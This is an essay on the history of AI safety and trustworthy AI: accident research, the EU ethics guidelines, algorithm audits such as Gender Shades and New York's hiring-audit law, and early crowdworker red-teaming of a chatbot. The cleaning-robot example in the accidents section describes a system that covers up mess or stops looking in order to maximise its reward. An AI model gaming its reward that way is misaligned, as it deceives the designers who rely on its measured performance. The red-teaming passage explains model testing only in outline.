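In hindsight this looks like what Rip and Voß call a clinching event, because it connected researchers who had something to offer with a source of money. But Rip and Voß had ministries and research councils in mind, and here most of the money came from one wealthy donor. Governments took longer to adopt the label. The White House science office helped organise a workshop on the safety and control of AI in June 2016, but no government held an "AI safety" summit until 2023.

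### Accidents in machine learning

Also in June 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that the designers of a machine-learning system did not intend. They thought it unnecessary to bring in superintelligent machines, and warned that doing so could make the discussion speculative. Their main example was a cleaning robot, which might go wrong in five ways:

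- It knocks over a vase because going round it would take longer, and its designers never told it that vases matter.
- Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it covers the mess up or stops looking.
- Its owner can't check every decision, so it has to learn from a few checks to throw away sweet wrappers and keep a stray phone.
- While trying out new ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
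- It learned to clean offices, and its habits turn out to be dangerous in a factory.

Researchers could easily reproduce such failures on a computer. For *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind built a set of small games on a grid. In one, a learning program has to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner. The score the program tries to raise does not penalise this, but a second score, hidden from the program, does. The researchers tested two recent learning programs on the games, and neither solved them satisfactorily.

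"AI safety" now covered claims that machine-learning researchers could test, such as whether a particular design causes a fault or a change removes it. This made the subject respectable in their field. Such tests did not settle the larger worry, because a fix that works in a simple grid environment is weak evidence about a far more capable system in the real world. People who feared human extinction could hope that the methods would carry over, and people who only wanted reliable robots did not have to share that fear.

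Because others also used the label "AI safety", it no longer made clear what people who feared AI were afraid of. During the later 2010s, many of them began using "alignment", which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that its designers, or people in general, want it to. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, instead used "existential safety" for work on preventing human extinction.

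Safety and alignment are different properties. A self-driving car that crashes because of a faulty sensor is unsafe, even though nothing is wrong with its goals. A system that helps a terrorist is aligned with its user but dangerous to everyone else, so a developer who shows that a model does what its users want has not shown that the model is safe.

### What the new field accepted as evidence

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe how the people most worried about extinction came to share ways of deciding what to believe. They trace this community to the early 2000s. Its members drew on effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that the long-term future should weigh heavily in present decisions) and the study of risks to humanity's existence. Ahmed and colleagues found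 that four activities kept the community together and produced its knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

The field recruited people from early on. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, and takes a job building language models while reading forum papers on how to make them safer. 80,000 Hours, a charity founded in Oxford in 2011 to advise people on careers that do good, had a guide to research on AI risk by 2016. Yampolskiy estimated that about 100 people were working fully on the problem that year, so a few dozen recruits would have made a difference.

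Forecasts gave these recruits a reason to hurry. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers. Collectively, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. But they gave the same odds of machines being able to do every job within about 120 years, although the two questions describe almost the same event. This inconsistency makes the survey poor evidence about the date, though it is still decent evidence that researchers took the possibility seriously.

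In late 2017, three organisers offered prizes for new work on alignment and received more than 40 entries. The top award of $5,000 went to a forum post classifying the ways a measure stops being useful once somebody tries to maximise it. The prizes rewarded good arguments because the judges could assess whether the reasoning was sound and original, but had no advanced AI system to check it on.

These habits suited a subject with few measurements, and forum posts appeared much faster than journal articles. But writers, judges and funders often shared the same assumptions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building an intellectual world outside the universities, the field shed academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. One of those strengths is anonymous review by sceptical outsiders, though it might also have stopped the field from starting, since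 many academics regarded its subject as science fiction.

Ahmed and colleagues describe only this community, so their study doesn't show that everyone who worked on AI safety reasoned the same way. It is also unclear who belonged to the field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simplest definition, that a project counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, and find that it conflicts with how people in the field talk. By that definition, researchers who measured racial bias in facial recognition were working on AI safety, though few of them called it that.

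### Europe chooses a name

European officials wanted a label for the kind of AI they hoped to encourage, and had several to choose from. Stix (2022) describes the competing labels in *Artificial intelligence by any other name*. "Ethical AI" usually meant systems in line with human values, but readers could take it to mean machines that behave morally. "AI for good" became the United Nations' name for projects that use AI to pursue its development goals. The Future of Life Institute promoted "beneficial AI" at a conference in Asilomar, California, and 5,720 people signed the conference's principles. "Responsible AI" was popular with companies and referred more to developers' conduct than to their systems.

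The European Commission published an AI strategy in 2018 that promised ethics guidelines, and in June it appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people from companies, universities and civil society to write them. Hasselbalch, a member of the group, writes in *Culture by design* that it changed its working title from "Trusted AI" to "Trustworthy AI". Members had concluded that persuading people to trust the technology was not enough, and that developers had to build systems that deserved that trust.

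The Commission also had an economic motive. Journalists and politicians were describing a global AI race led by the United States and China, and the guidelines presented trustworthiness as a way for European companies to gain a competitive advantage. The Commission had about 700 expert groups and seldom built a policy statement around the work of one. When this group delivered its guidelines in March 2019, the Commission agreed almost at once to publish a statement supporting them. Rip and Voß's account fits this case better than the Puerto Rico case, because here officials were looking for a distinctive policy and experts supplied one under a name that suited both.

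### Three pillars and seven requirements

The group's first draft, of December 2018, called for AI to have an "ethical purpose", which included respect for rights and regulations, and to be technically robust, because well-meaning developers can still cause harm through incompetence. In the final version, of April 2019, trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust, and the group extended robustness to cover a system's effects on society.

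The group derived seven requirements from four ethical principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability). They call for very different evidence:

| Requirement | Examples of relevant evidence |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Trials of whether staff notice and overrule the system's mistakes |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy tests and simulated attacks |
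| Privacy and data governance | Inspection of how the developer collects, stores and deletes data |
| Transparency | Records of how the system works, and checks on whether users understand what they are told |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Comparisons of results for different groups of people |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Measurements of energy use, and studies of effects on work or democracy |
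| Accountability | Proof that somebody investigates complaints and puts mistakes right |

These requirements name the right subjects for an assessment, but the group set no pass marks, so a developer could accept all seven without knowing how accurate or fair its system had to be. There is also no agreed way to measure a system's effect on democracy. Stix, who had coordinated the group, is therefore generous in considering the requirements clear and verifiable.

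The guidelines came with a trial list of questions for developers, and the group published a revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, in July 2020. The trial list asked, for example, whether the developer had assessed the system's impact on fundamental rights. Such questions are useful prompts, but a "yes" shows only that the developer did an assessment. A bank could truthfully answer "yes" even if it had found that its credit software treated women unfairly and done nothing about it. Use of the list was voluntary, and companies judged their own answers.

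### The phrase travels without its definition

In May 2019, a month after the EU's final guidelines appeared, 42 countries adopted principles for trustworthy AI drawn up by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Stix found that these matched many, but not all, of the EU's requirements. The G20 countries then took their principles from the OECD and did not define trustworthy AI. When the EU and the United States promised in 2021 to develop trustworthy AI together, they cited the OECD's principles but not the EU's own guidelines.

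Stix also compared American policy documents from before and after the EU's first draft. None of the earlier ones she reviewed used any version of the phrase. In 2019 NIST, the American standards agency, published a plan for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI without explaining what "trustworthy" added to the other two words. The following year President Trump signed an executive order that had "Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence" in its title but didn't clearly explain the concept. The timing suggests European influence, but Stix cautions that the Americans may have come up with the phrase independently, since so many similar ones were in use.

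In 2023, NIST listed "safe" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The EU's list also includes safety as a component of trustworthiness. Under the simplest definition of AI safety, however, unfairness and loss of privacy count as safety problems. Because either label can include the other, a government's choice between them is weak evidence of which harms it intends to examine.

### Whether a machine can deserve trust

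The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022) quotes his reason: "Machines are not trustworthy; only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)."

Many philosophers distinguish trust from reliance. Someone who relies on a shelf to hold books is disappointed if it collapses, but someone who trusts a friend to keep a secret feels betrayed if the friend tells it, because they expected the friend to care about the commitment. On this view, an AI system can be reliable, but people can't trust it in this sense because it has no goodwill or commitments.

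If people see the system itself as what they trusted, they may blame it when it fails and forget to ask who built it, tested it or decided to use it. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that the companies behind AI should answer for it just as carmakers answer for cars. The philosopher Mark Ryan proposed replacing "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI".

Others think the philosophers' definition of trust is too narrow. Matthias Braun, Hannah Bleher and Patrik Hummel point out that people speak of trusting a prosthesis, a guide dog or an institution. The prosthesis supports their argument best because it is the only example closely comparable to software. A guide dog responds to its owner, and an institution consists of people who can make promises.

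Freiman sympathizes with the critics but doubts that they will change anybody's vocabulary. By 2022 policymakers, investors and engineers were all using the phrase, and he thought correcting them would waste effort. He would rather have scholars study who has power over AI and why some people distrust it. He is probably right about the vocabulary, but Ryan's proposal would have had one clear advantage, since people can check a company's claim that its system is reliable by testing how often it fails.

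### Whether the term lost its meaning or never had one

Stix complains that "trustworthy AI" conflates at least five meanings. It can mean that people trust the technology to work properly and safely, that it deserves its users' trust, that users see it as trustworthy, that they experience it as trustworthy, or that it deserves everyone's trust. A developer would need technical tests to support the first claim and a survey of users to support the third. If these meanings aren't kept separate, a company could present evidence that customers like its product as evidence that the product is safe. To show that someone can be trusted without being trustworthy, Stix cites the "Tinder Swindler", a conman whose victims trusted him completely.

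She also fears that the term will lose its meaning through repetition. No law limits what a company may call trustworthy, so marketing departments can use the word without meeting any of the seven requirements. She suggests, perhaps not quite seriously, writing "trustworthy AI™" for systems that meet the original definition.

In *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024) argue that the term "trustworthy AI" was open to different meanings from the beginning. They call it an empty signifier, a concept Wullweber had applied to nanotechnology. Lawyers could read "trustworthy" as lawful, ethicists as ethical and companies as robust. Stamboliev and Christiaens think this made agreement possible, but on terms that favoured industry.

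They argue that the guidelines put ethics second, as a "fire extinguisher" for problems that companies have already created. They also complain that the group discussed conflicts between ethical principles but not between ethics and profit, and never asked whether Europe should build some systems at all. Finally, they object that the questions in the assessment list address a "you" who can only be a manager, and that the guidelines mention consulting outsiders only briefly.

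The argument about the list is the strongest, because anyone can check it against the list's questions. The other two go too far. The group told developers to assess risks to fundamental rights before building a system, and said a project should not go ahead in its existing form if nobody could find an ethically acceptable trade-off. Stamboliev and Christiaens also treat robustness as industry's demand, although people who feared dangerous AI wanted it at least as much. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group while it wrote the guidelines, partly answers the criticism about enforcement by noting that the Commission had given the group no power to make binding rules.

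Metzinger's testimony supports the charge of industry influence more directly than a close reading of the guidelines does. He helped draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and he reported that industry members insisted on removing the phrase. The published guidelines refer to "critical concerns" instead. He was a disappointed participant, but he also called the guidelines the best platform then available for the next stage of the debate.

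*The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which grew out of discussions among heads of research institutes at George Washington University, offers another explanation. It argues that people can't agree on a definition because each holds one of four conflicting worldviews. A "technocratic" person wants to measure trustworthiness, while a "relational" one thinks of trust as part of a social contract. A "critical" person asks who has power over whom, and a "pragmatic" one relies on "pedestrian verification". If a hospital bought diagnostic software, the technocratic person might ask what its error rate is, the relational one whether a doctor would answer for its mistakes, and the critical one who could refuse to have it used on them. The pragmatic one might compare its first hundred diagnoses with a doctor's.

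The paper calls trust a boundary object and argues for a framework that accepts the contradictions. That may help people cooperate, but the museum Star and Griesemer studied in their work on boundary objects also had strict rules for recording specimens. Supporters of trustworthy AI shared a list of subjects but not a method, so one group's evidence was often of little use to another.

### From trusting systems to checking claims

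*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) shifted attention from the system to its developer. Its 59 authors came from OpenAI, Google, universities and research institutes. They noted that more than 80 organisations had published AI principles, but that outsiders could not easily tell whether a developer followed its own. They wrote that airline passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because laws, institutions and technical practices back its claims, not because of its publicity.

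"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" recommends that AI developers make verifiable claims, which it defines as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. "We take privacy seriously" is too vague to qualify, but an auditor with access to the servers can check "We delete every recording within 30 days" by looking for older recordings. In this sense, a developer is trustworthy if it routinely provides enough evidence for its claims. This avoids Metzinger's objection, since a company consists of people who can keep or break commitments.

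Brundage and colleagues made ten recommendations. Some were technical, such as better methods for understanding how a model reaches its outputs, and others concerned computer hardware. Four concerned institutions: third-party audits, red-team exercises, rewards for people who report bias or safety faults, and sharing information about incidents. An outside auditor could examine material that a developer wanted to keep secret, then publicly confirm or refute the developer's claims. But nobody had established methods for auditing AI systems or decided who should pay, so Brundage and colleagues recommended only a task force to study the options. They suggested that auditors could borrow the notations engineers use to set out safety cases.

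Practices with separate histories had now come together under "trustworthy AI", and red-teaming gained another purpose. The Pentagon's red teams existed to find weaknesses and advise on them. Brundage and colleagues wanted AI developers to find weaknesses too, but they also thought that knowing a developer had a red team could make its safety claims more credible, provided the team's methods were effective and demonstrably in use. If that condition isn't met, a red team's existence shows that the developer spent money looking for faults, but not what the team found or whether anyone fixed it.

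Another difficulty is that developers choose which claims to make. A company could prove that its model protects privacy and stay silent about whether the model helps people build weapons. The paper acknowledged that it was unclear which claims were most important to verify and that some important claims could not be verified at all. It left governments and standards bodies to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

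### Trustworthiness becomes a matter of risk

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes the expert group's guidelines as the backbone of the Act's approach to trustworthiness. Legislators cited the guidelines in the Act's non-binding preamble and turned the seven requirements into legal duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that covers many uses in education, border control and the courts. The Act bans a few uses and leaves most low-risk systems alone.

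Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, which include rules on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. A system that passes receives the CE mark, also used on toys and lifts. For most high-risk software that isn't part of another regulated product, the provider may assess the evidence itself. The Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, but leaves it to providers and technical standards to define that level for a particular use.

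The assessment covers the system as it was when the provider assessed it. Ferrario describes a hospital that uses AI to decide which emergency patients are most urgent. During an outbreak, the provider retrains the system every night for about a month and changes how it explains its decisions. Its accuracy stays the same, but many doctors think it is now a different system, and the provider disagrees. Under the Act, a system counts as new and needs a new assessment if it undergoes a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The rule is sensible because old evidence can become outdated, but the hospital and the provider could still disagree about whether the retraining had affected compliance.

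In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2024) argue that the EU has confused trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. The Act requires providers to reduce risks until those that remain are "judged to be acceptable", and the EU presents the systems that pass as trustworthy. Laux and colleagues reviewed research on trust in public institutions and their use of AI, and concluded that the EU had adopted a simplistic idea of trust. They doubt that certification will reliably make citizens trust AI, and warn that people may trust systems that don't deserve it or distrust systems that do.

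The EU can reasonably argue that a regulator can inspect a company's risk controls but cannot inspect trust. Safety regulators have used acceptable risk as an enforceable standard for decades, but they did not usually tell the public that a licence made a power station trustworthy. A woman whose benefit claim was refused with the help of certified software may accept that the software's risks are low and still have good reason to distrust the office that uses it, if nobody there will explain the decision or hear her appeal.

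## Algorithm audits: from outside investigation to legal requirement (2014–2025)

Researchers had already been auditing algorithms for several years, mostly without asking the companies' permission, when Brundage and colleagues recommended in 2020 that outside auditors check AI developers' claims. The word "audit" soon also covered companies' reviews of their own products and checks that a law requires them to buy.

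### Testing platforms from outside

In 1960 American Airlines launched SABRE, a reservation system that travel agents came to use for most airlines' flights. The airline's staff noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so the company adjusted the ranking to favour its own flights, including some longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The airline's president told Congress that it had built the system to gain this advantage. In 1984 regulators ordered the operators of reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

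In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) used this episode to ask how the public could check online platforms, which seldom disclose how they rank anything. They proposed adapting the paired tests that researchers had used on landlords and employers. No single landlord matters much in those tests, but a search engine may have up to 98% of a country's market, so auditing it means investigating one company, which has strong reason to resist.

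Sandvig and his colleagues described five ways to do it:

- Researchers read the platform's code. This is less useful than it sounds, because an algorithm's behaviour depends on the data it receives. Reddit had published part of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed about what it did.
- They ask users what the platform shows them. Users forget, and nobody has controlled the conditions, so it is hard to work out what caused any difference.
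- They write a program that sends the platform many requests. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used this method to discover that Netflix sorted its films into 76,897 categories.
- They create false accounts that differ in one characteristic, such as apparent race, and compare the results. This is the closest equivalent to a paired test.
- They recruit many real people, paid or volunteer, to carry out set tasks and report what they see.

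They thought the last method was the most promising, partly for legal reasons. American computer-crime law appeared to forbid a program from posing as a user but to allow hiring a person to behave like a program, a distinction they considered absurd. Sandvig and other researchers later challenged the law, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that breaking a website's terms of service alone was not a crime under it.

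Like a paired test of a landlord, such an audit can show that a platform treats people differently, but not how much difference is acceptable. Sandvig and colleagues noted that algorithms had no equivalent of the published accounting rules that financial auditors can consult. An outside auditor therefore had to set a standard as well as gather evidence.

### Gender Shades

The best-known outside audit found differences so large that it needed no precise criterion. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. None of the companies had documented how well its product did on existing test sets. Even good scores on those sets would have shown little about how the products did on darker-skinned people, since lighter-skinned people made up about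 80% of one widely used set and 86% of another.

Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision about each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which they divided into "lighter" and "darker". They ran the photographs through the three products in April and May 2017, with these error rates:

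| Company | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | All faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Microsoft's product was right about 94% of the time overall but misclassified one darker-skinned woman in five, which a customer would not have guessed from the overall figure alone.

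Poor photographs were a possible explanation, because the pictures from the European parliaments tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose parliament had consistent, high-quality photographs of both lighter- and darker-skinned members. They found the same pattern there. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and made no mistakes on the other groups. The companies' training photographs may also have lacked certain facial shapes or styles of dress and hair, so skin colour may not be the whole cause.

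They sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, the following February. All three released new versions. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. They also tested two companies that were not in the original audit. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and the product from Kairos, a smaller firm, misclassified 22.5%.

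This suggests that naming companies works, but it isn't conclusive, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017 and they may have been improving too. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, which is better evidence.

IBM also ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found. It had counted only the faces that its software classified with at least 99% confidence. Whoever chooses the scoring rule can change the result a great deal, and a reader who sees only IBM's percentage can't tell that the other faces were left out.

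*Gender Shades* also became part of the debate about police use of facial recognition, although police use the software to check whether two photographs show the same person. Software could be good at that and bad at guessing sex, which *Gender Shades* had tested. In 2019, however, the standards agency NIST tested 189 algorithms on matching faces and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. After the protests against racism in June 2020, IBM left the facial recognition market, and Microsoft and Amazon suspended sales to the police.

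### Auditing from inside the company

Buolamwini and Gebru could test products only after release and could not see the training data. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed that companies audit their own systems before release. Eight of its nine authors worked at Google. The paper took its methods from aircraft manufacturing, medical device manufacturing and internal auditing in finance, and illustrated them with two invented projects, a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles and a tool for screening reports of child abuse.

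The audit has five stages:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors ask what the product is for, which of the company's ethical principles apply to it and whom it might harm. A faulty photo booth mostly annoys or excludes people, but a faulty screening tool could lead to a child's death or break up a family.
2. **Mapping.** They find out who built each part, interview those people and start a list of ways the product could fail. The booth might not recognise the expressions of autistic people, or of people from cultures in which one doesn't smile broadly for a photograph.
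3. **Collecting documents.** They check that the engineers have described the model and its training data, and may require them to write any missing records. The data for the booth turn out to consist mainly of younger faces, with about 78% of the people aged 45 or under.
4. **Testing.** They try to cause the failures on their list, then rank each risk by how likely and how severe it is.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's principles and agree on a plan with the engineers. The company might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces, and might cancel the screening tool altogether. The auditors write a report and keep a file from which somebody could later reconstruct the decisions.

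An employee auditing their own company's product can see training data, abandoned versions and internal records that an outsider can't, and can recommend stopping the product before it hurts anyone. The audit can also produce documents for outside auditors to use later.

Internal audits are less independent than outside ones. Raji and colleagues accept that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and warn that the audit could become reputation management. The auditors also measure the product against principles the company chose and report mainly to its managers, who need not publish anything. Raji and colleagues left it to others to establish what counts as passing under their framework, such as how small the gap must be when a product works less well for one group than another.

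Later that year Gebru, who had helped write the framework, left Google in a dispute over a paper criticising large language models. She said she was fired, and Google said she had resigned. The paper was not an internal audit, but the dispute showed how vulnerable employees can be when they criticise their employer's products. Outsiders who hear that a company has audited itself can reasonably conclude that somebody looked for problems, but they would need to see the audit file to conclude more.

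### New York makes audits compulsory

New York City's Local Law 144, which the council passed in 2021 and the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires audits of software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer must have an independent auditor check the software every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, must publish a summary of the results on its website, and must tell candidates that it uses such software. The penalty is $500 for a first breach and $1,500 for later ones, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

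The calculation at the centre of the audit is simple. Suppose that an employer's software considers 200 women and 300 men, and selects 60 of the women and 135 of the men for interview. The selection rates are:

women: 60 / 200 = 30%

men: 135 / 300 = 45%

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group:

30% / 45% = 0.67

Women are therefore getting interviews at two-thirds the rate of men. Local Law 144 doesn't require the employer to reduce this gap. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer has met its audit duty once it publishes the 0.67, and would also have met it by publishing 0.20. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

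AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* describes any ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination, but that threshold comes from guidelines that several federal agencies adopted in 1978, not from the city's law. Under those guidelines, officials generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". To reach four-fifths in the example, the software would have had to select 72 of the women, or 36%.

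The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb. Officials may also consider whether the difference could be due to chance. If men and women were equally likely to be selected, a gap this large among 500 candidates would arise less than once in a thousand times, so it is almost certainly not due to chance. If the software had selected six of 20 women and nine of 20 men, the ratio would also be 0.67, but the gap could easily be due to chance. An employer with a low ratio can try to show that its selection method is necessary for the job.

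The impact ratio is weaker evidence than a paired test because the auditor compares all applicants rather than matched candidates. If the women in the example had less relevant experience, a fair system might still select fewer of them. If they were better qualified than the men, a ratio of 1.0 could hide discrimination.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) finds that the city's rules also let auditors decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may exclude some past data, such as data from a particular period, if they disclose the choice. Two competent auditors could therefore publish different ratios for the same software.

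### What a missing audit means

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant would, for audit reports and notices to candidates. The students found 18 audit reports, fewer than one for every twenty employers, and 13 notices.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. An employer needs an audit only if it uses software that the law covers, and LegalReader points out that employers decide this for themselves. The city's rules cover software whose score outweighs every other factor, but may not cover software that merely informs a recruiter. A student looking at an employer's website can't see how much weight a recruiter gives to a score. Nor can the student tell whether the employer has no such software, has decided that its software is exempt, has put the audit on an obscure page or is ignoring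 the law.

The published ratios may also look better than the unpublished ones would. An employer whose ratio is 0.67 may worry that rejected candidates will use it in a lawsuit, and so has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

Publishing the audits was supposed to help job applicants. Columbia News Service reports that, according to the researchers, most employers that complied had buried the information among other disclosures or written it in impenetrable jargon. Consumer Reports, which took part in the study, concludes in *New Research* that applicants can't be expected to find or use the audits.

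The city's own checks did not resolve the uncertainty. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches, according to AI Audits USA.

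The difference is good evidence that the department had not looked hard enough. It does not show that 17 companies broke the law, since these were potential breaches and one company could account for several. It also does not show whether anyone's software discriminated. As Michael Power might have predicted, the department promised to enforce the law more actively.

### Audits of large platforms in Europe

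The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires a broader kind of audit. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year to check whether they have met their duties under the Act. Some duties are fairly easy to check, such as telling users why their posts were removed. Others are much harder to check, such as the duty to assess the risks a service poses to elections, children and fundamental rights, and to respond with measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective".

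The auditor must reach a reasonable level of assurance, the higher of the two levels that financial auditors use, and give an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor recommends changes. The company then has a month to explain how it will carry them out or to justify refusing. In this respect the Act is stricter than Local Law 144, which does not require a company to respond to a bad result.

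Auditors under the Digital Services Act have no equivalent of accounting rules for deciding whether a video platform has done enough to protect teenagers. They have to develop criteria for each duty, partly from the benchmarks the company uses to monitor itself, so two auditors could both report a high level of assurance and mean different things by it.

Companies published most of the first audit reports in late 2024. Large accounting firms such as EY, KPMG and Deloitte had done much of the work. The auditors reached both positive and negative conclusions about particular duties, so they were not simply approving whatever their clients had done. But a negative conclusion about a missing explanation to users is easier to defend than one about harm to democracy, so comparing platforms requires checking which duties each auditor criticised.

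The Act calls these auditors independent. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) classifies them as internal, because it defines an internal auditor as one who has a contract with the company being audited. This puts an accounting firm that audits a platform in the same category as the employees in Raji's framework, while Buolamwini and Gebru count as external. The classification seems harsh on the accounting firms, since the Act restricts the other services they can sell to the same client, but it draws attention to who pays the auditors, which was also the problem with Enron's auditors.

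### The charge of audit-washing

Critics use "audit-washing" for audits that make a company look accountable without making it so. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) credits Birhane and her colleagues with the warning that powerful interests can use audits this way.

HireVue, an American company that sells software for assessing job candidates, faced a charge of this kind after it publicised a favourable audit by an outside firm in January 2021. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution objected that the audit had covered only one use of the company's software and had not examined the products that had attracted the most criticism. Even if the auditors did what HireVue hired them to do, a reader of the announcement could mistake a finding about one product for a finding about the whole company.

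Nobody knows how common this is, but there is some evidence about how often audits change anything. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, together with examples from journalists, campaigners, regulators, law firms and consultants. They found that it was fairly uncommon for an audit to lead to a result such as a redesigned product, a recall or a new rule. Their academic sample came from computing conferences and left out economics and sociology, where many paired tests appear, so it is better evidence about computer scientists' audits than about audits in general.

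In their account, an audit includes measuring a system's performance, finding out what harm people are suffering, stating the standard the system ought to meet, and bringing the result to people who can act on it. Many of the academic studies stopped at measurement. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru also named the companies, gave them time to respond and took the results to the press.

A regulator can go further. *Can AI be Accountable?* gives the example of the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which fined TikTok in 2023 for misusing children's data. TikTok could not dismiss that finding as it might have dismissed a conference paper. But calling the investigation an audit broadens the term again and makes audits look more effective than most are.

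Defenders of compulsory audits reply that even weak ones build up a record and give auditors practice. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) make a similar case in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They collected audits done under Local Law 144 to identify problems that other cities and states could avoid, including unreliable data and the limited range of groups the law covers. Both work for Eticas.ai, an auditing firm that has built software to help employers comply with the law, so they stand to gain from more such laws. Their point doesn't depend on their motives, however, since Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) also used the published reports to draw lessons for lawmakers in *Auditing the Audits*. They could not have done so if employers had kept the reports private.

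Financial auditors improved their methods after the McKesson & Robbins fraud, which gives the defenders some support. But that reform was possible because investigators could look for the company's inventory and prove it wasn't there. Nobody can use New York's published ratios to find what is missing in the same way. A public register of every employer that uses hiring software, including those that consider themselves exempt, would let researchers distinguish employers with nothing to audit from those that haven't done their audits.

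## Red-teaming: from simulated attack to general model testing (2020–2026)

Developers of language models turned to red-teaming to find harms they hadn't thought of. A language model can write about almost anything, so they can't list in advance all the ways it might do harm, whereas an auditor of hiring software knows what to look for, such as a gap between the selection rates of men and women. In computer security, red-teaming meant a simulated attack on an organisation's defences. Model developers kept the name, but their red teams mostly tried to provoke a model into writing something it shouldn't.

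### Crowdworkers provoke a chatbot

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran one of the first large red-teaming exercises. It recruited 324 Americans, nearly all of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). Each talked with an AI assistant and tried to "make the AI behave badly". At every turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, with Anthropic leaving workers to judge for themselves what was harmful. Afterwards the worker rated the attempt from 0 (unsuccessful) to 4 (very successful). Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks and used many of the workers' choices to train safer models.

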